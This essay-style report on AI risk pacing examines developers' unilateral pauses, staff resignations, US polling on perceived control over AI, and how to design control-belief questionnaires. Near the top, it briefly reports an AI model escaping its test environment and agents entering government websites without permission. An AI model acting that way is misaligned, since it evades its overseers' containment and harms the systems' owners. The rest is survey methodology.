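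The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of the second were legally difficult without government support. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, responded favourably. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, describes a later statement in which Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, and stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

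Praise for a joint slowdown is like a pledge in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where people pledged to pay and then did not. The companies' separate actions are better evidence of what they will do when others have not agreed to join.

| When | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | A model's escape from its test environment |
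| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents entering government websites without permission |
| Late September | OpenAI | Held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of the company's safety standard |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
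| From 30 November | Anthropic | Began a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve their successors | Fear that AI will improve itself too fast to control |

The second cause of the August pause was early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the shift of resources to safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the second in three months.

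The September pause is the clearest case of a developer stopping alone. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI did not make the pause conditional on anyone else joining, and it restarted after 11 days. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes frontier training that now runs without live internet access, so the company did change how it works.

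But this precaution could work alone. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's systems, and stopping the agents would prevent that whatever Anthropic or Google did. A company in that position also has to think about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. The pause therefore shows that a developer will accept some competitive disadvantage to control its own models, but not that it will hold back when it thinks a rival will do the dangerous thing instead.

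Anthropic's delay is a somewhat better test, because Amodei denies that any incident caused it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But this delay could also achieve something without other companies joining in, because it let Anthropic move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

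Of the precautions, the 14-day wait depends most on rivals and is the weakest. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure, while Amodei calls the wait a small first step and may lengthen it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer extremely inadequate and asks readers to suppose that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, thought could greatly reduce the risk. These totals overstate the delay, because staff and older models would keep working during each wait. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic alone is doing about a sixth to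 a quarter of what it thinks everyone should do.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and wants developers to prove that their safeguards work at agreed thresholds. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

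A visible line would help companies see who had crossed it, but it would not show where the real danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also agree on a target, but they had no reason to keep contributing when their own share cost them more than they gained from it. An agreed perplexity score would need penalties to enforce it. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or how to pass the check.

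### Leaving a company or staying

Employees face a smaller version of the same problem. A safety researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model can expect the company to give the job to someone else.

Some employees have left anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting The New York Times, notes that an Anthropic employee resigned over safety days before Amodei's September essay appeared. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) names Jacob Coxon as a researcher who resigned that month and says he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger then rose sharply. Digital Market Reports says that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture broken.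 OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*.

Employees who leave can reduce the risk by depriving the company of their skills and by warning outsiders, who may believe the warning because the person gave up a well-paid job to give it. Losing an employee has little effect if the company can easily find a replacement. The warning may have a large effect, but each person can resign only once, and the tenth resignation will probably attract less attention than the first.

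The argument for staying depends on what a replacement would do. If a careful engineer finds ten serious faults a year and a replacement would find eight, staying means two more faults are found each year, which helps as long as managers act on the engineer's reports. Staff also have information and ways to raise concerns that outsiders lack. Anthropic's policy requires it to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, accept anonymous complaints about broken safety rules and protect the people who make them. Those rules are of little use if everyone who cares about safety has left. The July letter also carried weight because its signatories still worked at the companies.

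Neither staying nor leaving is right for everyone. An engineer has good reason to stay if their reports lead to fixes, but less reason if managers ignore three warnings in a row, which shows that the job offers less influence than it seemed to. If most of the doubters leave, though, the people who remain will be those who are surest that the company has the risk under control. Managers may then become more confident simply because they hear fewer objections.

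### A judgement or an excuse?

A company's managers may say that a lone precaution is useless because they have thought about it and believe it, or because the precaution is expensive and the argument sounds responsible. These motives can also mix, since executives who would lose a lot of money by pausing may sincerely believe that pausing is futile without having looked very hard for reasons to think otherwise.

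Anthropic had something to gain from a joint slowdown, which might preserve its lead, because slowing down alone would give that lead away. Karpf points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it went public in November. The timing of the February revision is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic says it acted before reaching the levels of capability at which its old promise would become hard to keep, but a company looking for a way out of the promise would choose the same moment.

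Overall, the record fits a sincere belief somewhat better than a pure excuse. A company that only wanted an excuse didn't need to delay a model by six weeks or let in outside evaluators. But how far each precaution goes seems to depend more on competitive pressure than on what the company thinks the danger requires.

Companies' future conduct could distinguish the two readings better than further essays. Managers who sincerely think that delaying alone is useless still have every reason to keep the precautions that work alone. They should do so even when business suffers, for instance by withdrawing a profitable product that criminals misuse. Better security is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it also protects trade secrets. If managers start using the argument about rivals to justify cuts in monitoring or testing, it has become an excuse, since rivals' behaviour does not make a company's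 own models any safer.

Sincere managers would also try to make their own argument obsolete by supporting rules that bind their own company, paying for ways to verify a rival's pause, and stating in advance which actions by which competitors would lead them to stop. An outside body would judge whether those conditions had been met. Anthropic's embedded evaluators and its proposals for legislation go in this direction. Its commitments on competitors do not go far enough, because Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence about its rivals is strong.

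A rival's pause is the best test of whether a company meant what it said. A sincere company will match the pause, or at least offer to, while one that was making excuses will find a new reason to continue, such as competition from China. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was too short to test anyone. Anthropic delayed its own training two months later, but there is no evidence that it was responding to OpenAI. Anthropic has said it will extend its present delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. A long extension would test OpenAI, which could no longer say that its closest rival was refusing to wait.

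## What do people believe about their control over AI risk, and how should it be measured?

Outsiders can judge a company's beliefs partly by its actions, but most evidence of what the general public believes comes from opinion polls. Pollsters have often asked Americans how worried they are about AI and what they want the government to do about it, but have seldom asked whether they think anyone can still reduce the danger.

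### Control over AI in daily life

The most direct question about control comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 US adults between 9 and 15 June 2025 how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives. Only 13% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. Most (61%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024.

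This question is about exposure to AI, not danger from it. Someone whose bank uses AI to assess loans and whose phone adds AI to every app may truthfully answer "none" and still believe that a regulator could prevent a catastrophe. Someone else may refuse to own a smartphone and feel fully in control at home, yet expect a global catastrophe.

People may also rate their control over something they can't observe. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* describes another Pew survey, which asked 3,488 adults about AI in their healthcare. Just over half felt they had little or no control over it, but 46% were unsure whether it had been used. White adults (60%) were more likely to report little or no control than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic (40%) adults. White patients are unlikely to have the least influence over their doctors, so they may have expected more influence.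 A low score can therefore reflect high expectations as well as powerlessness.

### Confidence in the government

Other questions concern whether the government can control AI, which is closer to the third link in the chain from a letter to a lower risk. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew between 17 and 23 February 2026. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar small decline in confidence in Fox News polls, where 39% were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36% in January 2026.

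In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether US government policy will "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". Six per cent said it certainly will, 26% that it probably will, 47% that it probably will not and 20% that it certainly will not.

The answers depended heavily on party. Among Republicans, 52% thought government policy would ensure appropriate use, compared with 20% of Democrats. A Republican administration was in office, and Gottfried and colleagues report that Democrats had recently become the more sceptical party on this subject. So these questions partly measure trust in whoever is in power, and Democrats who expect nothing from this administration may become much more optimistic under the next one.

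Even the 20% who chose "certainly will not" were predicting what the government will do. A voter could choose that answer out of frustration with a government they believe could act, so the answer does not by itself show fatalism.

Americans also disagree about who should control AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. So pollsters who ask whether "AI can be controlled" need to specify who would control it.

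### Should AI slow down, and can it?

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown, several pollsters asked about catastrophe and the pace of AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll for the news outlet Politico. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes one by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third.

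| Poll | Date and sample | What people fear | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 US adults | 17% are "almost certain" AI could destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 US adults | 64% think AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly | About 80% want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control |
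| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, US adults | 38% are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 35% somewhat | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow down |

Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and preferred slowing development to stopping it.

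All these questions about pace measure what people think should happen, not whether they think anyone could still slow AI down. A person can support a pause even if they think it is impossible.

One older poll provides weak evidence that many people hold such a view. Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. If both figures describe the same sample, at least 42% agreed with both statements. Some of them may think AI ought to slow down but won't, while others may just think it wise to learn new skills either way.

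Journalists sometimes interpret answers about danger as beliefs about control. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) calls the 17% in the Politico poll "quite fatalistic", but these respondents said only that they were almost certain AI *could* destroy humanity. A respondent might believe that and be equally certain that a treaty would prevent it.

Interviews are no clearer. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is losing work to self-driving trucks, as saying "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He may mean that he has no influence over AI, or that nobody does. He added that AI is "going to evolve", which sounds more like the second, but a reporter would have to ask him to be sure.

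Small differences in wording also make trends hard to interpret. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Without them, Pew's figure was 75%. So it is unclear whether opinion stayed the same over those seven months, and the similar figures don't show that the summer's incidents had no effect.

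### Worry without marches

In Politico's poll, 37% of Americans said the risk was at least significant, which corresponds to roughly 100 million adults. A march of 100,000 people would involve one in a thousand of them. The photograph with Fortune's article shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph doesn't show the size of a movement, but this group was far smaller than the crowd of several hundred thousand, and by some estimates a million, that rallied against nuclear weapons in the same city in June 1982.

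Low control beliefs could explain part of the difference, but so could several more ordinary facts. Most people do very little about any political issue, as Fiske pointed out about nuclear war. The antinuclear movement had decades to build organisations that could hold large rallies, while widespread alarm about AI is recent. And people who tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may rarely think about it.

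People seem readier to object when the decision is local. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults, four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. A resident who opposes a data centre knows which council will decide and can see whether it is built. But many residents object because of noise or electricity bills, so their opposition may have nothing to do with fear of an AI catastrophe.

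Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported in May that the backlash was already showing signs of slowing the industry. Executives at several leading AI companies had told its reporters that they considered AI as inevitable as the rise of the internet. If Axios is right about the backlash, the public may have more influence than the executives or people like Theusch suppose.

### When AI threatens jobs

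The best evidence that beliefs about AI affect political engagement concerns jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates. They were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology than other respondents, even after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

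The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples, one with 1,202 people in the UK and a replication with 1,200 in the US. Participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour or one in which it creates new work. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

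A sense of lost control is one plausible reason. A worker who expects AI to take their job whatever voters want has little reason to attend a public meeting about it. But the study did not examine the psychological mechanism, according to the University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work. Anger at politicians or gloom could produce the same result. To find out, researchers would at least have to ask participants, after they have read the text, how much they think voters can influence AI.

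The experiments compared a bleak scenario with a hopeful one, so the difference in results could mean that the bleak text discouraged political engagement, the hopeful text encouraged it, or both. Adding a control group that read nothing about jobs would distinguish these possibilities.

Granulo suggests that officials could counter the effect by stressing that voters can still shape the course of AI. This is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it, because they varied what AI does to jobs rather than how much say voters have over AI. They also measured people's willingness to engage rather than whether they actually engaged, and unemployment is a very different threat from catastrophe.

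*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that the people who see AI as a substitute for workers are the ones who favour taxing and regulating it. They belong to the 37.5% of respondents who expect AI to have a range of bad economic effects. This finding is compatible with the previous one, although the two seem opposed, because people can support a tax on AI without doing anything to bring it about.

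### What existing questionnaires measure

Psychologists have developed several scales that sound suitable for this subject but measure something else.

AI self-efficacy scales measure people's confidence in using AI. Wang and Chuang's scale has 22 items on technical skill, comfort with AI and similar topics. It can help a university decide which students need training, but it cannot identify people who feel powerless over AI risk. An engineer who builds AI agents may score near the top and still think that nothing will stop a catastrophe.

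Studies that apply protection motivation theory to AI come closer, since they measure beliefs about threats as well as abilities. But they mostly cover precautions people can take alone, such as checking a chatbot's answers or not giving it private data. The results may therefore apply to AI catastrophe no better than results about seat belts do.

Fatalism scales have the opposite problem of being too general. The scale Shen, Condit and Wright published in 2009 measures belief in predetermination, belief in luck, and pessimism, mainly about health. A person may reject the idea that fate decides who gets cancer and still be certain that competition between companies makes an AI disaster unavoidable. Schatz made the same criticism of studies of political activism that used general measures of control.

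Ordinary polls do not fill the gap either. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose any number of descriptions from a list. More than half chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", but the list did not include "powerless" or "resigned". The nearest options were "overwhelmed" (14%) and "indifferent" (11%). A resigned person might have chosen either of these, "concerned", or all three.

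### Bandura's rules

The main rule in Bandura's 2006 guide to building self-efficacy scales is that no scale suits every purpose, so researchers must write new questions for each kind of activity. The questions should use "can" rather than "will", because "will" measures intention, and should cover people's current ability rather than ability they hope to acquire. People answer on a scale from 0 (cannot do at all) to 100 (highly certain can do), which captures finer differences than a five-point scale.

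Bandura also recommended grading the tasks by difficulty. If a questionnaire asks only whether people can write one letter to a legislator, nearly everyone may give the top score of 100, and the researcher learns little about how they differ. The Chinese mask surveys had this problem. Harder questions could ask whether people can write again after getting no reply, argue their case at a public meeting, or give up one evening a week for a year. These questions also suit sustained precaution better, because they include the obstacles that make people stop.

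The guide also recommends that people answer in private, since they may exaggerate their confidence in front of an interviewer. Pollsters could easily follow this advice.

### Does "I can't" mean "I don't want to"?

Williams and Rhodes (2016), in *The Confounded Self-Efficacy Construct*, objected that Bandura's "can" questions don't work as intended. People who say "I can't get up at five to go running" usually mean that they don't want to enough, not that they are physically unable to. If people answer questionnaires in the same way, a high self-efficacy score partly reflects motivation. Self-efficacy would then predict behaviour well simply because people tend to do what they want to do.

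A 1982 experiment by Irving Kirsch illustrates the objection using snakes, which Bandura often used in his own research. Kirsch asked people how confident they were that they could approach a snake, and that they could throw a ball of paper into a basket. Many who had said they could not approach the snake changed their minds when he asked them to imagine a large reward. The reward made much less difference to their confidence about throwing the paper, because money can make people willing to put up with fear but can't improve their aim.

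Writing to a legislator is more like approaching the snake, since almost every adult could do it for £1,000. A person who scores 30 out of 100 on "Can you write to your legislator about AI?" may therefore lack the ability, or may just find the idea tedious. In the German COVID-19 survey, self-efficacy and intention correlated at up to 0.90, which shows how serious this confusion between ability and willingness can be.

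Bandura's side has a good reply to part of this. Making yourself do something dull when you are tired is an ability, and people differ in it. Someone who sincerely doubts they could keep writing letters for two years is reporting a real limitation, even though each letter is easy.

Williams and Rhodes suggest asking people whether they could do something if they really wanted to, and measuring motivation separately. This probably makes the answers more accurate but less useful for prediction, because most people will say they could write a letter if they wanted to. That would still be worth knowing, because it would show that ability is not the main obstacle and that training people to write letters would help only a few.

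### A question for each link

The sample questionnaire below follows the chain from a letter to a lower risk. It has five questions because the second link involves both collective and participative efficacy.

Participants would first read a short description of a proposed law, such as one requiring independent inspectors to test the most powerful AI models before release. Half would then read about catastrophic misuse and half about loss of control. The danger people have in mind matters because someone may trust inspectors to stop a criminal but not to stop an AI system that hides what it is doing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

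| Belief | Question | Meaning of 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | If you really wanted to, could you write to your legislator about this law within a month? | Certain I could not; certain I could |
| Collective efficacy | Suppose 50,000 people write. How likely are their letters to help the law pass? | No chance; certain |
| Participative efficacy | Suppose those people are already writing. How much would your letter add to what they achieve? | Nothing; a great deal |
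| Government control | Suppose the law passes. How likely is the government to make AI companies obey it? | No chance; certain |
| Response efficacy | Suppose the companies obey it. How likely is the risk of catastrophe to fall? | No chance; certain |

The word "suppose" lets the researcher measure belief in each link separately. Without it, a person who thinks the law will never pass might answer 0 to every later question, and the researcher could not tell which link they doubted.

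Two more questions would not count toward the total. The first would measure how much people want to write, to address the objection from Williams and Rhodes. The second would measure how much of the risk people think individuals, companies and governments could still remove together if they did everything they could. This would distinguish fatalists about the danger, who would answer "none", from people who doubt only this law.

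Pollsters who don't have room for seven questions could add just two. The first would ask whether the American and Chinese governments could slow the development of powerful AI if both wanted to, and the second would ask whether respondents expect them to try. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second thinks that AI can still be slowed but won't be. Current polls can't distinguish that person from someone who thinks it is already too late.

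### Same total, different problem

Suppose Dev and Elena both fill in the questionnaire. Dev has just moved to a new district, doesn't know who represents it and finds formal letters hard to write. Elena used to work for a regulator that companies ignored.

| Belief | Dev | Elena |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 20 | 95 |
| Collective efficacy | 80 | 80 |
| Participative efficacy | 70 | 70 |
| Government control | 80 | 5 |
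| Response efficacy | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 325 | 325 |

Half an hour's help with a letter might be enough for Dev, but it would be useless to Elena, who can already write one and thinks companies will ignore the law. A researcher who added up their answers, as most psychological scales do, would miss this difference and treat the two as having the same sense of control.

Multiplying the answers better shows how well each of them expects the campaign to work. If we read the answers about collective efficacy, government control and response efficacy as probabilities, Dev's imply a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75) that 50,000 letters would help pass a law that companies obey and that lowers the risk. Elena's imply a 3% chance (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.75).

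The product should not replace the separate answers, however. People who write "80" seldom mean exactly 80%, and multiplying three rough numbers makes the errors larger. The product also doesn't show which answer is lowest, and the lowest answer is usually the most informative for deciding how to help someone.

### Do people really hold five separate beliefs?

The five beliefs are logically distinct, but people may not think about them separately. Someone in a hopeful mood may give high answers to every question. Before using the questionnaire, researchers would need to have a few dozen people think aloud as they answer it in interviews, and rewrite any question they misunderstand.

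They would then need at least three questions for each belief, since one question can't show whether a belief is distinct from the others. They could test this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. With 2,000 respondents, they could use one half to see how the questions group together and the other half to check whether the grouping holds.

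If the five-part structure is right, the questions about government control should correlate more strongly with each other than with the questions about response efficacy. In the 1990 study of antinuclear activity, individual and collective efficacy correlated at 0.77, which gives some reason to doubt the structure. If all five beliefs correlate at 0.9, a single score would work nearly as well as five, and people like Dev and Elena must be rare.

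Researchers should also check that the questions work the same way for different groups. Given the CBS News results, answers about government control will probably change when a different party takes office. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking half the respondents about "the present government" and the other half about "a government that made this a priority".

### Asking the same people again

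A single survey can't show whether a control belief lasts or whether it comes before action. The Annenberg surveys are a useful model because 1,241 of their respondents took part in both waves, a retention rate of 93%. For each of the four questions Annenberg tested, the correlation between people's answers in the two waves was between 0.55 and 0.66.

Such a correlation is hard to interpret by itself, because people may have changed their minds or answered carelessly on one occasion. A retest after a short interval, when few people have had time to change their minds, can help separate the two. Suppose that answers correlate at 0.8 after two weeks and at 0.6 after four months. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, a rough estimate of the belief's stability, adjusted for careless answers.

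Answers can also be stable in this sense when the average changes. If every respondent became ten points less confident, the correlation would still be perfect. Researchers would have to report both the correlation and the change in the average, particularly after an event such as a new law or a serious AI accident.

Two survey waves are too few to study precautions that have to last. The Austrian flood survey found almost nothing over 18 months, partly because so little happened between its two waves. Six waves over two or three years would have a better chance of including an event that changes people's beliefs. They would also show whether people lose confidence before or after they stop taking precautions.

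### Watching what people do

The most important test is whether the answers predict observable behaviour. A week after the questionnaire, respondents could get a link to a page that sends a real letter to their legislator. The delay makes it less likely that people write only to be consistent with their answers. With consent, the researchers would record who sends a letter and repeat the offer every three months for two years.

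Probably few people would send a letter. If 3% of 2,000 respondents did, those 60 people would be enough to detect large differences but not small ones. So researchers should also offer something easier, such as donating part of the survey payment. Sending a letter every quarter for two years would come closest to sustained precaution, but very few people might do it, and the study would need a much larger sample to learn anything about them.

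The researchers should adjust for how worried people are, how much they want to act and whether they have written to a legislator before. If the control questions then don't predict who writes letters, the questionnaire may only be measuring motivation, as Williams and Rhodes would suspect. If they do, the researchers should test whether the total or the weakest link predicts letters better. If the weakest link does, the case for asking about each link separately would be much stronger.

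Researchers can also check the questionnaire by giving it to people with known histories. Campaigners who have written letters for years should score higher on most links than people who have never written one. The questionnaire should also distinguish former campaigners who stopped because they lost faith in the campaign from those who stopped because they were exhausted.

### Pessimistic or mistaken?

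People who believe they have little control over AI risk may be right. To check, researchers could put the same questions to people who know about each link. Legislators' staff can estimate how much letters matter, regulators and lawyers can judge whether a law would bind companies, and AI safety researchers can judge whether obeying it would lower the risk. The best check on self-efficacy is whether the person manages to send the letter.

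Suppose most of the regulators and lawyers put the chance that companies would have to obey the law between 30% and 70%. Elena's answer of 5% then looks too pessimistic, and evidence about how similar laws have worked might change it. If most of them instead answer between 2% and 15%, Elena is right and Dev, at 80%, is mistaken. It would then be wrong to reassure Elena, and legislators would need to write a law that is easier to enforce.

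This comparison depends on how much the experts agree. If safety researchers' estimates of the chance that the law would lower the risk range from 5% to 90%, almost no one in the public can be called wrong. So the method will work better for the political links than for the technical one. Experts can also have an interest in the answer. A developer's staff may overrate their own safety methods, so researchers should also recruit experts from outside the industry and report the two groups separately.

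Participative efficacy is also hard to measure, but for a different reason. The probability that one letter decides the fate of a law may be one in 100,000 or less, which is too small to express on a scale from 0 to 100. People would instead have to choose between options such as one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. Their answers would probably show that many letter-writers overestimate their influence. Campaigners would then have to decide whether to tell them, even though some might then not write. A letter can still be justified at long odds when the stakes are high, so campaigners would do better to be open about the odds and explain the stakes.

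## What strengthens people's sense of control over AI risk, and does action follow?

Someone like Dev, who finds formal letters hard to write, needs different help from someone like Elena, who thinks AI companies would ignore the law. Bandura's theory suggests what might help each of them. It lists four sources of self-efficacy, which are a person's own successes, other people's successes, persuasion, and bodily and emotional state. The theory gives the most weight to a person's own successes, but nearly all the experiments on AI risk have tested persuasion, perhaps because it is much easier to show 1,000 people an article than to help them succeed at something.

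The same sources may also affect people's beliefs about the later steps by which a letter might reduce risk, but less directly than they affect self-efficacy. For example, someone who has sent one letter has good evidence that they can send another, but almost no evidence that a law would bind developers.

### A person's own successes

If a workshop on AI policy ends with everyone writing to their legislator, Dev will have done what seemed too hard. A workshop can't produce a new law, so strengthening belief in the later links takes a longer project.

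Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, tested a six-week course on climate change at the University of Amsterdam. In weekly three-hour sessions, students studied past movements, met activists and planned campaigns. The researchers compared 31 of them with 27 students who did not take the course. Both groups reported every evening what they had done about the climate that day, over three two-week periods before the course, after it and three months later. The table shows how the course group changed relative to the comparison group.

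| | Just after the course | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | No clear change | No clear change |
| Collective efficacy | Higher | Still higher |
| Belief that local action can spread | Higher | Still higher |
| Civic participation, advocacy and activism | Higher | No clear difference |

The students kept believing in collective action for longer than they kept taking part in it. This may be partly because the last surveys fell in the summer holidays, and students said they lost momentum once the group broke up. Only 35 people supplied enough data for the three-month comparison of behaviour, so the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. The researchers also couldn't assign students at random, and they left out anyone who came to fewer than three sessions, so the 31 students were probably keener than most.

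The course was a weak test of whether success builds confidence, because the students planned campaigns but never ran them, which disappointed them. Winning a real campaign should give people more confidence. This is hard to prove, because groups that win usually start with more members, money and confidence than groups that lose. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing close results. If one council rejects a data centre by five votes to four and another approves one by the same margin, the campaigners against each probably had similar chances beforehand. With enough of these votes, researchers could see whether winners feel more able to influence AI policy than losers, and whether they still do a year later.

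Any gain in perceived control may be narrow. Residents who stop a data centre learn that their council listens, but not whether a government can make a developer test its models. A win can also be reversed, for instance if a state overrules the council.

A citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public hears evidence and makes recommendations, is easier to study because the people not picked in the lottery form a natural comparison group. Members practise discussing a technical subject, which should help their self-efficacy. Their belief that the government can control AI will probably depend on what ministers do with the recommendations. A survey on the assembly's last day is too early to measure this, and it may record hope that members would lose after a year without an official response.

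None of the AI studies described here tested a local win or an assembly, so any estimate of how long the benefits last is a guess. The Dutch course suggests that belief in collective action can stay higher for at least three months, but that action may fade sooner once the group stops meeting.

Learning the size of one's own contribution seems to be a poor substitute for experiencing success. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many strategies in one experiment, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not motivate them to change. Telling people how little one letter matters might not motivate them either.

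### Other people's successes

A campaign on AI could describe how California and New York came to require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. This might make AI risk seem more manageable, much as news of buildings that survived an earthquake made damage seem more preventable to McClure's participants.

The largest test of success stories concerns climate change. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages among 31,324 Americans. One message described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Participants who received this message also read that taking action could make them happier and bring them closer to others, and wrote about their own experiences of it.

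This message raised a combined score for public advocacy by ten percentage points and a score for political advocacy by six, compared with no message. It had the largest effect on both, though a message about keeping America's natural treasures pure was not clearly less effective.

Promises, such as one to attend a climate march, made up a good part of those scores. Participants could also write a real letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, and 41% of the control group did. A message that presented climate action as patriotic increased letter writing the most, raising the odds by 27%, which would take 41% to about 47%. The message about purity increased real donations the most. So the success stories did most for a mixture of promises and easy actions, but not for letters or donations, which took more effort or money.

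Follow-up experiments suggested that the stories and the promised emotional rewards worked better together than alone. A message that combined efficacy with a threat worked less well, which is discouraging for campaigners on AI risk, who can hardly avoid mentioning the threat. The effects may also have been brief. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again after two weeks, but too few replied (only a quarter) to show whether the effects had lasted.

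Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They gave each of 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 messages or a passage from a literary text, then offered everyone the dull task of searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

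No message led people to plant more trees, and four seemed to lead them to plant fewer. Those four took the longest to get through, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, five of the 11 appeared to increase tree planting, but a message about effective collective action was not among them.

### Persuasion: the AI experiments

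A master's project from the University of Oxford, probably from summer 2023, comes closest among AI experiments to testing a control belief. Its author, Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. All three covered misuse and loss of control. The fearful article dealt only with the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

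| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of an existential catastrophe | The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it. It was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between articles could be chance |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
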